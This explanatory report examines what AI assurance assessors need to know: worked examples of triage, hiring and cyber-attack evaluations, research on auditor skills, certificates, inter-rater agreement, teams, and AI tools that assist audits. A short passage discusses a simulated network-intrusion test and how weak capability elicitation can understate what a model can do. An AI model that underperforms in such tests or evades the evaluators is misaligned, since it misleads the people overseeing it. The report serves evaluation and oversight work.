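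Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool sent it 200 pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's, and the tool treated both résumés in every pair alike. That is fair evidence that names don't affect the tool's decisions. But the tool might reject anyone with a year-long gap in employment, and the test would miss this because both résumés in a pair have the same work history. If 30% of the women who apply and 10% of the men have such a gap, and the tool accepts everyone else, it selects 70% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. An assessor who knows employment law would recognise a possible case of disparate impact and ask whether the job justifies the rule. The rule of three doesn't help here, because the possible failure is a difference between groups, which no single rejection reveals.

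In the cyber-attack test, a failure means that the model broke into a simulated company network, which it never did in 200 attempts. Even a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would matter, because an attacker who could try 100 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). The larger doubt is whether capability elicitation was adequate. If the testers gave the model poor instructions, few tools or little time, a skilled attacker might get much more out of it. Running the same weak set-up 3,000 times would lower the calculated limit to 0.1% without making the conclusion any safer. AISI includes appropriate logs among the things evaluators need to get right. In this test, logs could show, for example, that the connection to the network had dropped in 150 of the 200 runs.

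| | Triage tool | Hiring tool | Cyber-attack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | A seriously ill patient has to wait | The tool unlawfully disadvantages a group | The model breaks in |
| What 200 clean tests could hide | Too few serious or unusual cases | A neutral-looking rule that excludes more women | A model that nobody pushed hard enough |
| Specialist knowledge | Clinical case mix | Employment law | Capability elicitation |

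Other skills are needed in every setting. The assessor needs enough statistics to be wary if 200 tests are only 20 cases repeated ten times. The assessor must also understand test design, read the underlying records instead of relying on the summary, and think independently, which no contract can guarantee. These general skills help an assessor notice that something may be missing from the evidence, but working out what it is often takes specialist knowledge.

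### Research on what assessors need to know

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills of AI auditors for the UK government's roadmap. It found that the knowledge essential to every audit role includes risks and how to reduce them, regulatory and ethical compliance, and the sector concerned. Auditors have to evaluate an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Those who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who carry out technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

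The Institute also found that assurance firms rely on in-house training for their auditors because the relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use. This lets new staff learn on real cases, but they also learn the firm's mistakes, and no outside examiner corrects them. Buyers also can't compare auditors trained only by their employers.

The roadmap summarises this research in a few bullet points and barely describes the method. It lists a roundtable with assurance providers on auditing skills as one of the government's sources, but doesn't report how many people took part or how the Institute decided that a skill was essential. The findings are therefore best read as an informed list of what practitioners think they need, not as evidence that auditors with these skills reach better conclusions.

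A framework from Carnegie Mellon University gives a more detailed picture of the work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give the assessor four tools:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life
- interview questions for each group, from executives to the people the system affects
- a "maturity matrix", which grades each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
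- a template for the report, with an overall grade

The matrix grades the process and the outcome separately. For the triage tool, an assessor might find that the vendor consulted nurses carefully (a good process) but that the tool still didn't fit the way the department works (a poor outcome). One of the four overall grades means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Giving that grade is more honest than writing a favourable report based on what the vendor chose to show.

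Two of the researchers tried the framework on two tools, one that tagged business documents for a large company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The document tool came about because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. Its developers barely consulted the intended users, and one participant described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never used it. In the housing case, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know what happened to people afterwards but had no way to find out.

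Six experts then reviewed the framework and generally thought it sound and usable. Two saw little risk that assessors would misapply it, while three thought errors could arise from gaps in assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements or poor preparation. One of the three said the errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system.

Adapting questions to the person answering them is an important skill that the trials add to the Turing Institute's list. One member of the housing staff found the questions so far from everyday work that they doubted their answers had helped. An assessor of the triage tool may learn nothing by asking a nurse about "post-deployment monitoring", but could learn a lot by asking what the nurse does when the screen seems wrong.

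The evidence for the framework is still limited. Its designers tested it themselves and found the experts through their own contacts. NIST helped to fund the work, as did a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. The designers did not collect the tools' data or performance results, so the trials hardly tested the half of the framework that concerns outcomes. An assessor who followed the same steps for the triage tool could learn who had chosen the 200 patients, but not how many were seriously ill. No two assessors applied the framework separately to the same system, so nobody yet knows whether they would give it the same grade.

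Carnegie Mellon's project is unusual in having had any test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a named quality standard.

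### What certificates and courses cover

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers one of the first certificates for AI auditors, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). It is open only to people who already hold an auditing or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* lists three domains: AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification*, a page by the training company Global Knowledge. Holders must complete 10 hours of AI training a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

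The entry rule makes sense because it means that every holder has already studied how to gather evidence and stay independent. However, it excludes a researcher who has built AI tests for years but never qualified as an auditor. A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows the rule of three, but it is much less suited to testing whether a candidate who reads a report of 200 clean tests would think to ask how many patients were seriously ill. The three domains are also general, so a holder could assess the hiring tool without having studied employment law, and the buyer couldn't tell this from the certificate.

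Courses in evaluation can also help people learn to judge evaluations, because someone who has built a test is more likely to recognise the weaknesses in another person's. The International Programme on AI Evaluation, first run in 2026, offered 150 hours of teaching and ended with students designing and carrying out an original evaluation. Demand for this training far exceeds the supply. The programme had more than 600 applicants for 40 places, according to Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*. It also teaches people to run evaluations, which is different from judging a vendor's evidence under a contract, with limited access and a client who hopes for a good report.

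Of the skills needed in the three settings, the ISACA certificate is strongest on audit practice and the evaluation course on test design. Neither certifies knowledge of a sector. ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence requirements, but for the bodies that certify management systems, and Britain's planned skills framework is unfinished. According to techUK, people in these jobs are "largely piecing it together themselves".

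Brundage and colleagues propose a foundational tier of accreditation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and extra training for graduate students and academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends different training for each role, with regular updates and possibly simulated failures. Examiners could similarly give candidates a realistic evaluation report with known flaws, such as the missing emergencies or the dropped connections, and count how many they find. This would test the skill directly, and candidates for healthcare and cybersecurity certificates could receive different reports.

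### How far assessors agree with each other

Assessors who share a skill should usually reach the same verdict on the same evidence. No published study appears to have given several assessors the same AI safety evaluation and compared their conclusions. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers use checklists to judge studies of models that predict illness.

Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six people, including epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts, independently judge 42 studies of models that predict a person's risk of skin cancer. The raters used PROBAST, a checklist of 20 questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and rated each study's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. The researchers measured agreement among the raters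 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The assessors rated the first 20 studies using only the published instructions, and their agreement on the overall rating was 0.07, barely better than chance. They then had two training sessions, discussed their disagreements in two four-hour meetings, and wrote a manual with rules specific to skin cancer studies. On the remaining 22 studies, agreement rose to about 0.48, which is moderate. Agreement on the analysis questions, which demand the most statistical judgement, rose only from 0.10 to about 0.29.

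The low initial agreement is a more secure finding than the improvement after training, because there was no untrained group for comparison and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also caution that agreement isn't correctness, since a group that trains together may learn to make the same mistake and another group could settle on different rules. The result still matters for AI assessors because statistics is one of the skills that carry over between settings, yet experienced people applied it differently until they had agreed on specific rules, and to some extent afterwards.

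Agreement was much higher in *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, where two reviewers who applied the same checklist to 19 studies reached 0.78 on a similar scale. Two people are more likely than six to share habits, which may explain part of the difference. Among the six assessors, some pairs also agreed closely before training, while others agreed less than chance would predict. A buyer who hires two assessors and gets matching reports can't tell whether the evidence was clear or the assessors think alike.

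*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small study in which two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and differed by more than one point only once. Most disagreements arose when documents described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no inspectable record showed that the system enforced it. A standard could reduce such disagreement by specifying what counts as proof.

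Other disagreements come from people's values, and no rule about evidence will remove them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and it was lowest for answers about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Each applied a coherent view consistently, so a longer training session would probably not have made them agree.

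These psychiatrists judged a model's answers rather than an evaluation, but evaluations often depend on such judgements. If a vendor reports no failures in 200 mental health conversations judged by one psychiatrist, another might have counted 20. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks. Some saw such disagreement as an obstacle to overcome, and one had held many training sessions to reduce it. Others thought it reflected real differences about what safety means. An assessor should ask how many experts marked the answers and how often they disagreed before any discussion, because a reported consensus may hide initial disagreement.

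### One expert or a team

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists what an AI auditor should know, from statistics and software engineering to business processes, corporate governance and law. Hardly anyone knows all of this, which is the main argument for teams. How much a team helps depends on whom it includes. If two assessors each have a 60% chance of spotting a flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 84% of the time. But if the flaw is that the evaluation leaves out a type of heart attack, and neither assessor has worked in a hospital, the second may add nothing.

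Medical researchers have built teams on this principle. For *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, a clinician and a data scientist independently judged each model, and a third person settled disagreements. The project's protocol, *Critical appraisal of machine learning prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, describes six months of weekly training meetings beforehand, which the team held because assessors often disagree. Such preparation is reasonable for a group that will judge many models of the same kind, but impractical for a firm that assesses one triage tool a year.

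Regulators vary the mix of specialists and generalists with the job. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which examines complex products itself. Public bodies that only oversee private auditors can rely more on generalists. This makes sense if the generalists can recognise a poor technical report, which New York City's officials struggled to do. Smaller organisations can share specialists. CIPFA's *Building trust in AI*, written for public finance staff, recommends that all internal auditors learn the basics of AI and that several organisations pool deeper skills such as detecting bias.

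A mixed team can still fail if its members defer to each other. The clinician may assume that the statistician has checked the sample, while the statistician assumes that the clinician has checked the patients. Each needs to know enough about the other's subject to ask useful questions. SFIA, an international framework for describing digital skills, uses the term "adjacent literacy" for this knowledge and distinguishes it from the skills a person needs to do a job. Under the framework, auditors should be able to question technical work closely without being responsible for running the system.

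The evidence favours general training first, because its lessons apply in every setting, and then training for a sector. It also favours mixed teams where a mistake could cause serious harm. General training alone is unlikely to be enough, since the skin cancer assessors needed rules written for their own subject before they agreed even moderately. No study has compared single experts with teams on AI evaluations, so the case for teams rests on the range of knowledge required and on practice in other fields. A single assessor may still be adequate for a low-risk tool, though *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* sensibly suggests that an audit lacking some expertise should state how that limits its conclusions.

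### What AI systems can do for assessors

AI systems are already good at finding faults in tests. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken test environments and faulty marking. It reported a major flaw in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of those from safety benchmarks. Human reviewers examined 56 of the major findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%, so the reported flaw rates may be somewhat too high. The agent fully identified only 14 of the 21 faults that one benchmark's maintainers had independently corrected. The study left out benchmarks with inherently subjective marking, where assessors of safety claims probably need the most help.

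Several models together find more faults than one does. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, compared five models with experts who had found 24 faults in a set of biology tasks. The best model identified 13 of them, and the five together identified 20. Checking 50 tasks cost less than $15. All five models also flagged a problem the experts had not, a reference answer that left out two samples without saying so. But the models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor points, and a person had to sort them. The researchers did most of the sorting in under an hour, so the work was manageable for people who knew the subject.

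*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in astrophysics papers with planted errors. AI reviewers with similar overall success rates caught noticeably different errors. An assessor who uses only one AI tool therefore can't treat a lack of flagged errors as a sign that the evidence is sound.

AI systems are less dependable at reaching verdicts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether medical chatbots had answered appropriately when important facts were missing. The share of a chatbot's answers rated appropriate could change by up to 20 percentage points depending on the judge. The ranking of the chatbots also changed when the researchers excluded judges made by the same company as the chatbot. If an AI judge marked the triage vendor's 200 tests, the assessor should ask which model it was and repeat the marking with another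 company's model.

Assessors also need to be able to evaluate the tools they use, because results can depend on how people set those tools up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the results of automated auditors, which probe a model for bad behaviour, can change with the background information they receive. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether the agents that help them attack a model use current techniques and how reliably those agents detect failures. The paper recommends recording the version of each auditing agent and testing the agents regularly alongside the system under audit.

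Two studies give different impressions of how close AI systems are to replacing the assessor. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested a group of AI agents on audits under IT-Grundschutz, a German computer security standard. The agents were very good at extracting information from documents but not precise enough to decide whether an organisation complied. The paper concludes that AI should act as an "intelligent pre-processor" for a human auditor. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) reports more encouraging results. An AI system graded 75 tools for medical research and came within one grade of the experts' consensus on 83% of them, while two experts came within one grade of each other on 75%. This comparison favours the AI system, because a consensus is usually steadier than one person's opinion. The system also matched the consensus exactly on only 29% of the tools. Because the experts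 themselves agreed only loosely, matching their consensus is weak evidence that a grade is correct.

Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies, so today's tools probably find more faults and judge more precisely. For the vendor's 200 tests, an AI system could already look for duplicate cases, check the answer key and read every log for dropped connections, which few human assessors have time to do. Even better models will need access to the hospital's records to compare the test patients with its case mix. A model also can't take professional responsibility for the report, so a person still has to decide whether up to 150 failures a day is acceptable, and answer for that decision if patients are harmed.
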